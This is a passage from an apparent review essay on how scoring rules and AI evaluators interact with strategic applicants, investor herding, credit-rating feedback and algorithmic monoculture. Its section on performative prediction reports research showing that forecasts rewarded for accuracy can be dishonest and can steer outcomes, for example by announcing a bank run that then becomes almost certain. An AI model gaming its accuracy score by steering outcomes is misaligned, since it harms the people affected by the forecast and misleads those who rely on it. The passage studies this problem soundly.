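The same paper studies rules that accept applicants with some probability, and in this example a lottery does surprisingly well. The chance of passing rises evenly from zero at a score of 6 to certainty at a score of 8. An extra point raises that chance by at most 50 percentage points, which is worth no more than an applicant must spend to get the point, so nobody gains by gaming. The funder gets 5% of its decisions wrong, the same error rate as with a fixed pass mark of 8.5, but under the fixed mark qualified applicants spend 0.19 each on raising their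 scores, and under the lottery they spend nothing. The drawback is that a group with a quality of 7 is accepted or rejected by the equivalent of a coin toss.

Costs also differ between people. If each point costs some applicants 1, perhaps because they write in a second language, they can raise their scores by only one point, and a mark of 9 excludes those with qualities between 7 and 8. Milli and colleagues prove that raising the mark widens the gap in burden between groups with different costs. The gap also widens if costs are equal but the qualified members of one group start with lower scores. Their example is grammatical errors, which may indicate carelessness in a native speaker's application but not in anyone else's. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, they found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs.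 They measured this difference in starting scores but had to assume what it costs to raise a score.

A single pass mark is also a simplification, because proposals have many features. Hardt and colleagues give a fast method for finding a nearly optimal rule when costs are "separable", and show that for general costs finding even a good approximation is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic, because they imply that for any two proposals, changing one of them into the other is free. If one proposal has good statistics but no pilot data, and another has pilot data but poor statistics, then either improving the statistics or adding the data must be free. This assumption in effect puts all proposals on a single line, so the best rule is a pass mark.

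### Effort that improves the project

Some of the changes applicants make in response to a rule are valuable. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) study when an evaluator who sees only people's features, not their effort, can get them to put that effort into real improvement.

Their main example is a student graded on a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework alone. If only the test counts, cheating earns 3 points an hour and studying earns 2. If both count equally, studying earns 4 points in total, while cheating or copying earns 3. Studying raises the overall grade fastest as long as the test makes up between a third and two thirds of it, even though cheating raises the test mark faster and copying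 raises the homework mark faster.

The teacher can get the student to study only if the student can't replace an hour of studying with less than an hour of cheating and copying. In this example, the replacement takes 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in total, so the teacher can succeed. If cheating and copying each brought 5 points an hour, the replacement would take 48 minutes in total, and no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could get the student to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. They also prove that if any such scheme works, a simple weighted sum works too, so a funder can't get around the problem with a more complicated formula.

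This gives the funder a reason to spread weight over parts of a proposal that real work improves together. A pilot study makes the methods, timetable and budget more convincing, whereas rewriting the timetable improves only the timetable. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that applicants understand the rule and know what each kind of effort achieves. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to applicants who may know neither.

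The teacher in the example knows that studying causes learning. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) points out that evaluators often lack such knowledge. Its example is a company that hires programmers partly on their contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more to get the job will improve. If good programmers simply like to contribute, the extra contributions will be gaming. Either explanation would fit the same correlation between contributing and skill in the company's records.

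Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule causes as the average true outcome after people adapt to it minus the average before. They prove that a general method for designing rules that cause improvement could also be used to discover which variables cause which, a known hard problem in statistics. Since their definition treats exposure to the rule like a medical treatment, a funder could in principle run a trial in which it tells a random half of its applicants what the evaluator rewards, then compares the two groups' projects years later.

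Some features are worth keeping in a score even though they don't themselves cause quality. A full table of preliminary results doesn't make a project good, but if running the pilot is the easiest way to fill the table, then rewarding the table will produce pilots. Miller and colleagues construct a case like this, in which changing a cause and its symptom together takes less effort than changing the symptom alone.

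### When some applicants are better at gaming than others

A pass mark of 9 worked perfectly in the earlier example because every applicant had to spend the same amount to raise their score by a point. If some applicants had to spend only 0.25 per point, they could add 4 points and pass with a quality of 5. A mark high enough to keep them out would also keep out good applicants who have to spend more per point.

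Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study this problem with continuous scores. Each applicant has a quality and a gaming ability, and the evaluator sees only the impression that the proposal makes:

impression = quality + weight × gaming ability.

The weight is how strongly the score depends on the impression. It multiplies gaming ability in the formula because people game more when more depends on the impression. Suppose one applicant has a quality of 7 and no gaming ability, and another has a quality of 5 and a gaming ability of 3. With a weight of 1, their impressions are 7 and 8, so the weaker applicant wins. With a weight of 0.5, their impressions are 7 and 6.5, so the better applicant wins. Frankel and Kartik call the information "muddled" because a strong impression may come from either trait. If everyone had the same gaming ability, the evaluator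 could subtract its effect.

In their numerical example, gaming ability varies as much as quality and is unrelated to it. An evaluator trained on proposals that nobody had gamed would use a weight of 1. Retraining brings the weight to a stable value of 0.68, but the optimal weight is 0.59. On a scale where giving everyone the average score has an error of 1, the error is 0.318 at the stable weight and 0.289 at the optimal weight. At a weight of 1 the error is at least 1, so the evaluator is no more accurate than one that gives everyone the average score.

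A weight below the stable one is better. The stable weight already fits the evaluator's data as well as possible, so reducing it slightly hardly worsens the fit, while gaming falls in proportion to the weight and the impressions become more informative. The optimal evaluator in the earlier pilot-study example exaggerated its forecasts, but here it should underreact, because a stronger reaction encourages gaming and makes the data less informative.

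This restraint is hard to keep up. Once applicants have adapted to a weight of 0.59, a regression on the new data gives a weight of 0.74, so the funder's analysts will say that the evaluator is ignoring useful information. They are right about this year's proposals, but next year's applicants would adapt to the higher weight. Frankel and Kartik add that competition makes restraint even harder, because a bank that ignores useful credit data loses out to banks that use it. They therefore expect a competitive market to end up at the stable weight. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested a rule that allows for manipulation in a field experiment in Kenya.

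Ball (2025), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, shows how an intermediary can help an audience by reading the features and passing on only a score. The audience then decides as it likes. The best score underweights some features to discourage gaming and overweights others so that it is still right on average. The audience can't undo the underweighting because it never sees the features, but if the score responded too weakly to quality overall, the audience would learn to rescale it. The audience makes better decisions with the best score than with all the features. In an online appendix, Ball proves that if gaming ability varies independently enough across the features, showing them all can never reveal quality completely.

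The advice to hold back assumes that gaming ability is worthless to the evaluator. But an investor may value it, thinking that a founder who can talk an evaluator into a high score can also talk customers into buying. Frankel and Kartik show that the evaluator should react more strongly than the stable rule does if gaming ability makes up a large enough share of what the evaluator wants to predict. That share is about 38% when gaming is as easy as in their example.

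### Hiding the rule

A funder could also avoid gaming by keeping its rule secret. If it used a mark of 7 and applicants had no idea what it rewarded, they would spend nothing on gaming and the funder would make no errors, a result that no public rule in the example matches.

Hardt and colleagues doubt that a scoring rule can stay secret, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from past decisions. In Germany, volunteers donated their data so that a campaign could reverse-engineer the credit agency SCHUFA's secret scoring rule. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. In practice, applicants usually know part of the rule.

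Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study this intermediate case in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. They consider an evaluator that designs its rule for applicants who will game it, then hides the rule. The "price of opacity" is the evaluator's error when applicants respond to their guess of the rule, minus its error when they respond to the true rule.

The pass-mark example shows how large this loss can be. Suppose the funder uses a mark of 9 and keeps it secret, and applicants guess 8.8. Those with qualities from 7 to 8.8 raise their scores to 8.8 and fail. Those between 8.8 and 9 think they are safe, change nothing, and also fail. The guess misclassifies only 2% of the original proposals, but the funder rejects an extra 20% of all applicants, or two thirds of the qualified ones. If applicants guess 9.2 instead, only those between 7 and 7.2 drop out, and the rest raise their scores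 a little more than they need to.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone whose result changes in this way would have passed under an open rule. They also prove that secrecy increases the evaluator's error rate whenever the share of such people is more than twice the error rate under an open rule. In other cases secrecy can reduce the error rate, for instance if most of the people it shuts out were unqualified.

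One study tested the effect of keeping a scoring rule secret, using 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper and simulated borrowers who inferred the rule from a sample of earlier decisions. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when borrowers had seen only a few decisions, and by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. About half of the qualified borrowers who would have passed under an open rule failed when they had little information. One simulated borrower would have got the loan with an honest application, but changed the application after seeing mostly rejections among friends and lost the loan. These figures depend on borrowers behaving as the model assumes, and the study used the site's own risk scores in place of actual repayment.

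A funder that publishes its scores but hides its rule leaves applicants half-informed, unless it publishes enough scores for them to infer the rule. If it then sets a high passing mark to allow for gaming, good applicants with poor contacts are the most likely to be wrongly rejected. Hiding the rule makes more sense for a new evaluator whose scores no outsider has seen.

### When rewriting costs almost nothing

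Language models change several of these assumptions, starting with the cost per point. To restore its cutoff in the pass-mark example, the funder has to set the mark at 7 + 1/cost. This gives 9 at a cost of 0.5 and 10, the top of the scale, at a cost of a third. Below a third, well before the cost reaches zero, no mark works. At a cost of 0.05, a group with a quality of zero can reach a score of 10 for half of what a pass is worth, and scores no longer indicate quality. Experiments are needed to measure how far rewriting can raise the scores that real AI evaluators give.

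Scores can remain informative even when applicants can easily rewrite their work. In Frankel and Kartik's model, gaming makes scores less informative because applicants differ in how well they do it. If every applicant uses the same language model equally well, those differences shrink, and so does the disadvantage of writing in a second language. The evaluator may then learn more about quality than before, as long as the scores don't pile up at the top of the scale. Scores are probably least informative during the transition, when only some applicants use the tools well. If the spread in gaming ability triples in Frankel and Kartik's example, the optimal weight on the score falls from 0.59 to a third, and the error at that weight rises from 0.289 to 0.556.

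Language models may also shift the balance between effort and gaming. Suppose a pilot study adds 2 points an hour to each of two sections of a proposal, and a language model lets an applicant add 10 points an hour to either section by rewriting it. The applicant can then match an hour of pilot work with 24 minutes of rewriting, and under Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition, no weighting of the two sections will lead the applicant to run the pilot. But if AI speeds up the pilot as much as the writing, the incentives stay the same, because the condition depends only on the ratio of the two rates. A table of preliminary results is a riskier case, because once a model can invent a plausible table, running the pilot is no longer the quickest way to fill it.

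Keeping a scoring rule secret also protects the evaluator less when applicants can ask a language model for advice. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1's advice on how people should divide their effort between features to raise a score. The models weren't given the exact scoring function, but in most settings their advice raised scores as much as the responses that theory predicts for people who know the rule. Some of the advice took more effort to follow than it was worth, but this matters less as the effort required falls.

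Frankel and Kartik's results suggest giving less weight to whatever is easiest to manipulate. They would base credit scores more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on current card use, if the history is harder to change. For a research funder, that means giving less weight to a proposal's prose and more to evidence that a language model can't produce, such as data already deposited, earlier results that others have reproduced, or a partner's signed commitment. But such evidence takes time and money to build, so this weighting would favour established groups over newcomers with equally good ideas.

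## Economic models of audiences that follow a published score

The models of gaming treat a pass as worth a fixed amount to the applicant. When a funder publishes its scores, though, the value of a high score depends on how other backers respond to it, and those backers watch each other as well as the score.

### Guessing what other backers will do

Suppose several backers are considering the same project. Each reads the proposal and gives it a private rating, and all of them see the funder's published score. One backer's private rating is 8, and the published score is 4. If ratings and scores are equally accurate, this backer's best estimate of the project's quality is 6.

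A backer who cared only about quality could stop there. But half-funded projects tend to fail, so each backer also wants to commit about as much as the others and has to guess what they think. The others have all seen the published 4 but not this backer's private 8. The backer expects their private ratings to average 6, so it expects their estimates to average 5, halfway between 6 and 4. By the same reasoning, it thinks they expect one another's estimates to average 4.5. Each further round of this reasoning gives a number closer to 4, because the published score is the only information that everyone shares.

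Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, built a model of this reasoning. They took the idea from Keynes, who compared investing to a beauty contest in which the judges try to guess each other's votes. Everyone in the model wants to be close to the truth and also close to everyone else, so the best choice is

choice = (1 − *r*) × expected truth + *r* × expected average choice,

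where *r* is the weight on matching, between 0 and 1. Write α for the precision of the public signal and β for the precision of each private one, precision being 1 divided by the variance of the error. In equilibrium, the public signal gets a weight of

α ÷ (α + (1 − *r*) × β).

When the two signals are equally precise and backers have no wish to match each other, the public signal's share is 1/2. A matching weight of 1/2 raises that share to 2/3, and the backer in the example acts on 5.33 instead of 6. If backers would rather avoid each other, perhaps because they are looking for neglected projects, the matching weight is negative. A matching weight of −1/2 lowers the public signal's share to 2/5.

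Each backer in the model acts rationally, but the group's choices are further from the truth than they need to be. If a private rating alone has an average squared error of 1, a backer who weights it equally with the published score has an error of 0.5, and one who gives the score a weight of 2/3 has an error of 0.556. Morris and Shin count the extra error as a pure loss, because in their model one person's gain from matching is another's loss. That is probably too harsh for research projects, because everyone involved benefits when a project attracts enough money to finish.

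### When a more accurate score does harm

If people care enough about matching, making the public signal more accurate can increase their average error. They shift their weight toward it faster than it improves. Morris and Shin show that this happens when

α ÷ β < (2*r* − 1) × (1 − *r*).

The paper became known as an argument against openness at central banks, but Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, objected that the paper supports openness. The right-hand side is positive only if *r* is above 1/2, and it peaks at 1/8 when *r* = 3/4, so harm requires a public signal with more than eight times the error variance of a private one. Svensson considers this very unlikely because central banks have far more data and staff than any single trader. A public signal as precise as a private one is also always better than none. With *r* = 3/4, the average error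 is 1 without a public signal, 1.33 with one an eighth as precise as a private signal, and 0.68 with one equally precise.

AI evaluators don't have a central bank's advantages, but their scores may be accurate enough for publishing them to help. If all errors are independent, the correlations in Yusuf's study (0.19 between the best model and a reviewer, 0.24 between two reviewers) imply that the model's error variance is a little under twice a reviewer's. By Svensson's formula, publishing the model's score would be better than publishing nothing unless *r* is above about 0.78.

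Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accept this arithmetic in their reply but question the assumption that errors are independent. In their example, half of the error variance in each private signal comes from a mistake that everybody shares, such as a flawed conventional wisdom. The central bank can publish its best estimate, which partly repeats the shared mistake, or a cruder estimate that avoids it. With *r* = 1/2, and a best estimate twice as precise as the crude one, the average error is 0.389 if the bank publishes the best estimate, 0.347 if it publishes the crude one, and 0.5 if it publishes nothing. Svensson answers that publishing the best estimate is better if the bank's data contain less of the shared mistake. An evaluator trained on reviewers' ratings may well repeat much of the shared mistake, especially if the backers also use language models to read proposals.

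The case for publishing is even weaker if what matters is the total a project receives. Suppose twenty backers contribute, and their private errors are independent. Without a published score, these errors largely cancel, and the average of their ratings has a squared error of 0.05. With an equally precise published score and *r* = 1/2, they all put two thirds of their weight on the same number, whose error does not cancel. The squared error of their average choice is then 0.45, nine times as large, even though each backer's own choice is more accurate. Morris and Shin make the same point about a central bank that cares about the whole economy's activity. They add that people who give their own information less weight have less reason to gather it, which here would mean that backers stop reading proposals.

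James and Lawler (2007) extend the model to a central bank that both acts on its information and announces it, and find that disclosure is then always undesirable. This gives a funder that awards its own money by the score a further reason for caution about publishing it.

### Copying earlier investors

Investors who don't care about matching each other may still copy earlier investors, because an earlier choice is evidence about the startup. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) says an informational cascade occurs when it is best for someone to follow the people ahead regardless of their own information. Suppose a startup is equally likely to be good or bad. Investors decide one after another whether to invest, and each has a private assessment that is right 70% of the time. They see earlier decisions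 but not the reasons for them.

The first investor follows their own private assessment, so the second can infer it from the decision. The second makes the same choice if their own assessment agrees, and tosses a coin if it disagrees, because the evidence is then balanced. If both invest, their decisions outweigh one unfavourable assessment, so the third invests whatever their own assessment was. The fourth therefore can't infer the third's assessment from that decision, and is in the same position as the third, as is every later investor. If the first two make different choices, the third is in the same position as the first.

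By the tenth investor, a cascade has almost certainly begun, and it is right about 75% of the time, hardly better than one investor alone. A majority vote of eleven investors who each relied on their own assessment would be right 92% of the time.

Suppose an AI evaluator publishes a verdict of "good" or "bad" before anyone invests. If the verdict is right 72% of the time, it is slightly more accurate than any one investor's private assessment. The first investor follows it even when the private assessment disagrees, and so does everyone else. The crowd is then right 72% of the time, which is worse than with no AI. If the verdict is right only 68% of the time, an investor who disagrees with it trusts the private assessment instead. The early decisions then reveal some of what investors privately know, and the crowd ends up right 80% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove the general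 point for a first decision-maker who is slightly better or slightly worse informed than the rest.

This result depends on investors making yes-or-no choices. If they choose amounts from a continuous range and others can see those amounts, each amount reveals how confident the investor is, and investors generally converge on the right choice. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), therefore treats both a complete halt to learning and efficient pooling of information as possible outcomes.

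Cascades are also fragile, because the followers add no evidence to what started them. One new piece of public information can reverse a cascade of a thousand investors. In one version of the model, where each investor's own judgment is right 75% of the time, the thousandth investor has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. This rises to 98% if an average of ten independent public signals arrive before then. A funder could therefore commission a second, independent assessment some months after the first, or hold back its score until the early backers have decided.

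A one-sided version of this can happen to papers. A referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper has a reason to reject it too, and a referee who learns of two rejections has a stronger reason. Only rejections can build up, because a single acceptance ends the process. A low AI score attached to a manuscript would act like an extra rejection before the first submission.

### Ratings that change the chance of default

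In the models so far, the project's quality is fixed and the audience only has to discover it. Credit ratings are different because they change the borrower's costs. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) models a firm whose interest payments rise when its rating falls. The owners can choose to default at any time. The rating agency wants only to be accurate, so it sets each rating to match the firm's actual chance of default.

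If the agency becomes stricter, the firm pays more interest, and its owners default at a level of cash flow they would previously have tolerated. Default becomes more likely, which makes the stricter ratings accurate. Likewise, if the agency becomes more lenient, the firm pays less interest and default becomes less likely, which makes the lenient ratings accurate. The same firm can therefore have a "soft" equilibrium with high ratings and few defaults, and a "tough" one with low ratings and many defaults, with equally accurate ratings in both.

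Manso computes an example with three equilibria, in which the firm's cash flow tends to return to a long-run average and bankruptcy destroys 20% of the firm's assets. The expected cost of bankruptcy is close to zero in the soft equilibrium and 10% of the value of the assets in the tough one. If cash flow instead follows the standard random-growth model of finance, there is only one equilibrium even with feedback, and small shocks change ratings gradually. With several equilibria, a small shock can eliminate the soft one and take a highly rated firm straight to default, which the rating industry calls a credit cliff.

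An accurate agency still needs a way to settle on one equilibrium. Stress tests may push it toward the tough one, because they examine whether the firm would survive a downgrade. Charging the firm a small fee for as long as it survives would push the agency toward the soft one. This is an unusual defence of letting firms pay for their own ratings, and it works only if the fee is too small to tempt the agency into inaccuracy.

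Competition between agencies doesn't reliably help. If the interest rate depends on the lower of two ratings, a strict agency can raise the firm's borrowing costs and so make its lenient rival's ratings inaccurate, which leaves only the tough equilibrium. If the rate depends on the higher rating, only the soft equilibrium survives. Of 50 loan contracts that one researcher checked by hand, 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average.

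The soft equilibrium is best in this model because bankruptcy is the only source of waste. Manso notes that tough ratings might be better if owners could also change what the firm invests in. Goldstein and Huang (2020), in *Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments*, study this kind of feedback from ratings to investment and find that inflated ratings can reduce economic efficiency.

### A startup whose score decides its funding

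The same logic applies to a startup that depends on investors. Suppose it has a 40% chance of success with funding and a 5% chance without it, and investors fund it only if an AI evaluator publishes a forecast of at least 25% (all invented numbers). Either 40% or 5% would be a correct forecast once published, because investors would fund the startup after the first and not after the second.

Retraining doesn't always lead to the better outcome, because the result depends on the evaluator's first forecast. If the first version gives startups of this kind a 30% chance of success, they get funding, 40% of them succeed, and the next version forecasts 40%. If the first version gives them 20%, they get no funding, 5% succeed, and the next version forecasts 5%. Funding a hundred such startups therefore produces 35 more successful companies, but the retrained evaluator's forecasts match the outcomes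 equally well in both cases. Investors could discover the difference by funding a few low-scoring startups at random.

The example assumes that investors move together. *Credit ratings and investments*, an experiment by Bayona, Peia and Vlahu, suggests that ratings can make them do so. They compared markets with and without a rating agency and found that ratings strongly affected where investors put their money. When funding affected the firms' results, ratings worked mainly by changing what investors believed about each other rather than about the firms. Inflated ratings tended to improve outcomes because they helped investors coordinate.

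### What a reward for accuracy favours

Both of the startup's forecasts are correct, but the 5% forecast scores better for accuracy. Its expected squared error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, compared with 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the 40% forecast. This is because the startup is almost certain to fail without funding, while its outcome with funding is much harder to predict. Rewarding accuracy therefore favours the forecast that leaves the startup without funding.

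Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study this incentive in general. A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives honest forecasts the best expected score as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is published. For every strictly proper rule, they construct a case in which the only honest forecast scores worse than some dishonest one. Under fairly mild assumptions, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 100% is almost never honest. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

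One example is a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a bank run. If it publishes a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, readers react so that the actual probability matches the forecast. The expected squared error is 0.09 for the 10% and 90% forecasts and 0.24 for the 60% forecast. But the lowest error, 0.054, comes from announcing a run with certainty, which raises its probability to 94.6%. The newspaper could have truthfully announced a 10% risk, but the accuracy rule gives a better score to the forecast that makes a run almost certain.

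Whether a real evaluator has this incentive depends on how its developers train and select it. Ordinary retraining treats last year's outcomes as fixed, so it doesn't reward a version for having changed them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that retraining, no-regret learning and prediction markets all produce honest or nearly honest forecasts. The incentive appears if a company releases several versions to different groups of investors and keeps whichever turns out most accurate. With startups like the one above, the company would end up keeping the pessimistic version, even though nobody intended that.

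A better scoring rule can remove most of the problem for yes-or-no outcomes if the forecaster's influence is limited, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this fails with three or more possible outcomes. Another approach asks for two forecasts, one for the startup with funding and one without. Investors would then see 40% and 5% side by side, which is the comparison they need. But only one of the two forecasts is tested, so a forecaster can misstate the other without penalty. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), earlier work had solved this only by having the decision-maker sometimes choose at random among all the options. The paper instead proposes setting forecasters against each other in a zero-sum contest. A more predictable outcome helps the competitors equally, so none of them gains by causing it. Manso's agencies also compete to be more accurate than each other and can still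 end up in the tough equilibrium, so the paired forecasts are probably as important as the contest.

### Learning and steering

How much an evaluator can gain by steering outcomes, rather than just learning to forecast them, depends on how strongly people respond to it. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes measuring this response by a firm's performative power, the largest average change in participants' data that the firm could cause by changing its algorithm. The data might be what participants click on or how they write their proposals. This measure covers every change the firm could make to its algorithm, whereas feedback strength covers only a one-unit change in a score.

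The definition needs no estimate of market share or prices, and an experiment on any single change gives a lower limit. Hardt and colleagues take theirs from a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who compared advertisements that only just won the first slot with ones that only just missed it. Moving from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per impression, a 21% increase over the second slot's average of about 0.023. A search company can make that change by slightly altering its scores when two advertisements are nearly tied. Researchers have measured similar effects directly in experiments with search rankings in people's browsers and with an artificial music market.

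To generalize from one viewer to the whole population, Hardt and colleagues assume that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another clicks on. This is reasonable for advertisements but not for backers who watch each other. Swapping two projects on a published list might have a much larger effect than showing the same swap to one backer, because one backer's choice can lead others to follow. The effect might also be smaller if the backers' budgets are already committed.

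Hardt and colleagues prove that the benefit of steering is at most four times the firm's performative power, multiplied by how fast its error changes with the data. A firm with little power therefore does almost as well by learning from past data. As participants divide among more competing firms, each firm's power shrinks toward zero and the market approaches a performatively stable state. If the firms collude, their power adds up and they can steer like a monopoly. Performative power doesn't measure whether the steering is harmful, which depends on where it leads.

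### When many funders use one model

If funders all license the same AI evaluator, they will reach the same verdicts even without colluding or publishing their scores.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model how sharing an algorithm affects the quality of decisions. Two firms each want to hire one candidate. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. They prove that, under two conditions, there is always an algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other does, even though the firms would hire better people if both kept their human evaluators. This happens because the algorithm's extra accuracy does not make up for the loss of a second opinion.

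The first condition is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate in either ranking is better on average than the second candidate in the same ranking. If this holds, a committee with two posts to fill should hire its first choice, then rank the remaining candidates from scratch before making its second hire. The second condition is that a firm choosing second does better if its competitor's ranking was less accurate.

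In a small example of the trap, two funders each support one of three proposals, whose true values are 10, 5 and 0. Each additional pair of proposals in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for a funder's own human reviewers and by 0.46 for the AI. The AI therefore puts the best proposal first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for human reviewers. The table gives the average value of the proposal that a funder supports.

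| This funder uses | Other funder uses its own reviewers | Other funder uses the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own reviewers | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The AI | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each funder does better with the AI in both columns, so both adopt it, and each funder's result falls from 6.21 to 6.18. When they share a ranking, the funder that chooses second gets no new information about the proposals that are left.

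The loss in this example is only half a percent, and it disappears if the AI is somewhat more accurate. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. Firms can also avoid part of the damage by taking each other's choices into account when they use the scores. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), firms do much better this way than when they all interview the top-scoring candidates and compete for the same few people.

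A small average loss can include large losses for individual applicants. Suppose five funders each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project. If their errors are independent, all five reject it once in 3,125 cases. If they use the same model, all five reject it once in five. The shared model also makes the mistake harder to find, because the rejected project gets no money and the only evidence left is a failure that matches its score. If the funders judged independently, another would usually fund the project, and its success would reveal the error.

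## Experiments with people who are judged or who see rankings

Models of gaming and imitation assume that people respond to an evaluator, and experiments can measure how strongly they do. When researchers randomly assign people to different evaluators, rules or rankings, later differences between the groups come from the assignment or from chance. Each experiment so far covers only part of the funder's situation. In some, applicants know that an AI will judge them but never see a score. In others, people receive private comments from an AI, earn money under a scoring rule, or see rankings based on an algorithm or on other people's choices.

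### Applicants who expect an AI to judge them

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. Most of the studies told one group that an AI or algorithm would assess them and another group that a person would. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college and rated, from 1 to 7, statements about how they would approach a task. Those who expected an AI averaged 6.00 on analytical statements such as "I would figure things out logically", compared with 5.59 for those who expected a person. On intuitive statements they averaged 4.20, compared with 4.82. Both gaps are a little over 0.4 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, someone from the AI group would give a more analytical answer than someone from the other group about 62% of the time.

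Goergen and colleagues also used a real application, because calling oneself logical in a survey has no consequences. They had 1,789 people apply for a place in a research pool by ranking four analytical and four intuitive attributes by how well each described them. The ranks of the analytical attributes add up to 10 if they take the top four places, 18 if the mix is even, and 26 if they take the bottom four. The median sum was 18 when a "qualified person" would assess the ranking and 16 when a "qualified algorithm" would, a difference equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places. The effect is small (a correlation of 0.11), and it didn't depend on how analytical participants thought the work would be.

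Evidence from an ordinary job market is weaker. On the freelancing site Upwork, Goergen and colleagues advertised the same event-planning job twice, once with an AI assessor and once with a human one. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical). They averaged 4.41 for the AI and 4.02 for the human, a barely statistically significant difference. Goergen and colleagues also couldn't properly randomize assignment on the site.

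People seem to give more analytical answers to an AI assessor because they believe it favors analytical qualities. In the college study, participants rated how far the assessor would put analytical qualities before intuitive ones, and gave the AI 5.79 and the person 4.19. This belief statistically accounted for about 0.30 of the 0.41-point gap in analytical answers, but that result is only suggestive because the researchers measured the belief and did not experimentally change it.

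Two later studies changed the belief. In the first, some participants wrote down why the algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected. Their median in the ranking task was 20, the same as with a human assessor, compared with 18 for participants who faced the algorithm without this exercise. In the second, some participants wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, and they presented themselves as slightly more intuitive than people who faced a human. A minute of writing removed the effect in the first study and reversed it in the second, so the effect may well change as people get used to newer AI systems.

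Applicants can also adapt their behaviour when they wrongly believe an AI is assessing them. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment firm's game-based tests. On average, they suspected that an algorithm had assessed them, and stronger suspicion was weakly correlated (0.12) with saying they had adjusted their behaviour more. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where one of the researchers works, the firm's software doesn't use AI.

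Many employers use an AI for the first stages and leave the final decision to a person. A study of this arrangement found a median of 19, compared with 18 for an AI alone and 20 for a person alone. Telling applicants that a person will make the final decision therefore reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

### Whether different people would be selected

If every applicant's score shifted by the same amount, an employer could raise its cut-off and select the same people as before. To see whether selection might change, Goergen and colleagues had 1,138 people describe their approach to tasks twice, at least four days apart. The first time, people with no assessor averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, those with a human assessor 5.60, and those with an AI assessor 5.85. Both kinds of assessment changed people's answers, but the AI changed them more than twice as much.

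Participants who faced an AI assessor once and a human assessor once scored an average of 6.00 with the AI and 5.52 with the human. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if a hypothetical employer wanted candidates with a score above 6, 27% of participants would be selected when assessed by an AI but not when assessed by a human.

That figure is not an estimate of what happens in hiring, because nobody was hired and the researchers chose the cut-off themselves, although other cut-offs gave similar patterns. The cut-off of 6 also equals the average answer under AI assessment, so a small change in answers can move many people across it. Some would have crossed it anyway, because people rarely give identical answers on two different days. The reported effect size implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, more than twice the average shift of 0.48. Part of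 that spread is noise, and part probably reflects real differences in how people respond to AI. Only those differences would stop an employer from correcting the problem with a higher cut-off.

None of these studies measured how well people would do the job. People who describe themselves as analytical are gaming the assessment if they then work the same way as before. Their work could improve if expecting an AI also makes them think harder about the task, but the exploratory results give little reason to expect this. In the two-stage study, participants who faced an AI also described themselves as less creative and less willing to take risks, and said they would put in less effort and give less thought to ethical and social considerations.

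### Reviewers who get private comments from an AI

At the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, an AI told peer reviewers directly what to change in their reviews, whereas job applicants usually have to guess what would improve an AI's assessment of them. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built the system on the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 and reported on it in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025). About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system posted comments on vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It gave no scores, and only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the comments, so this is evidence about a private AI judgement.

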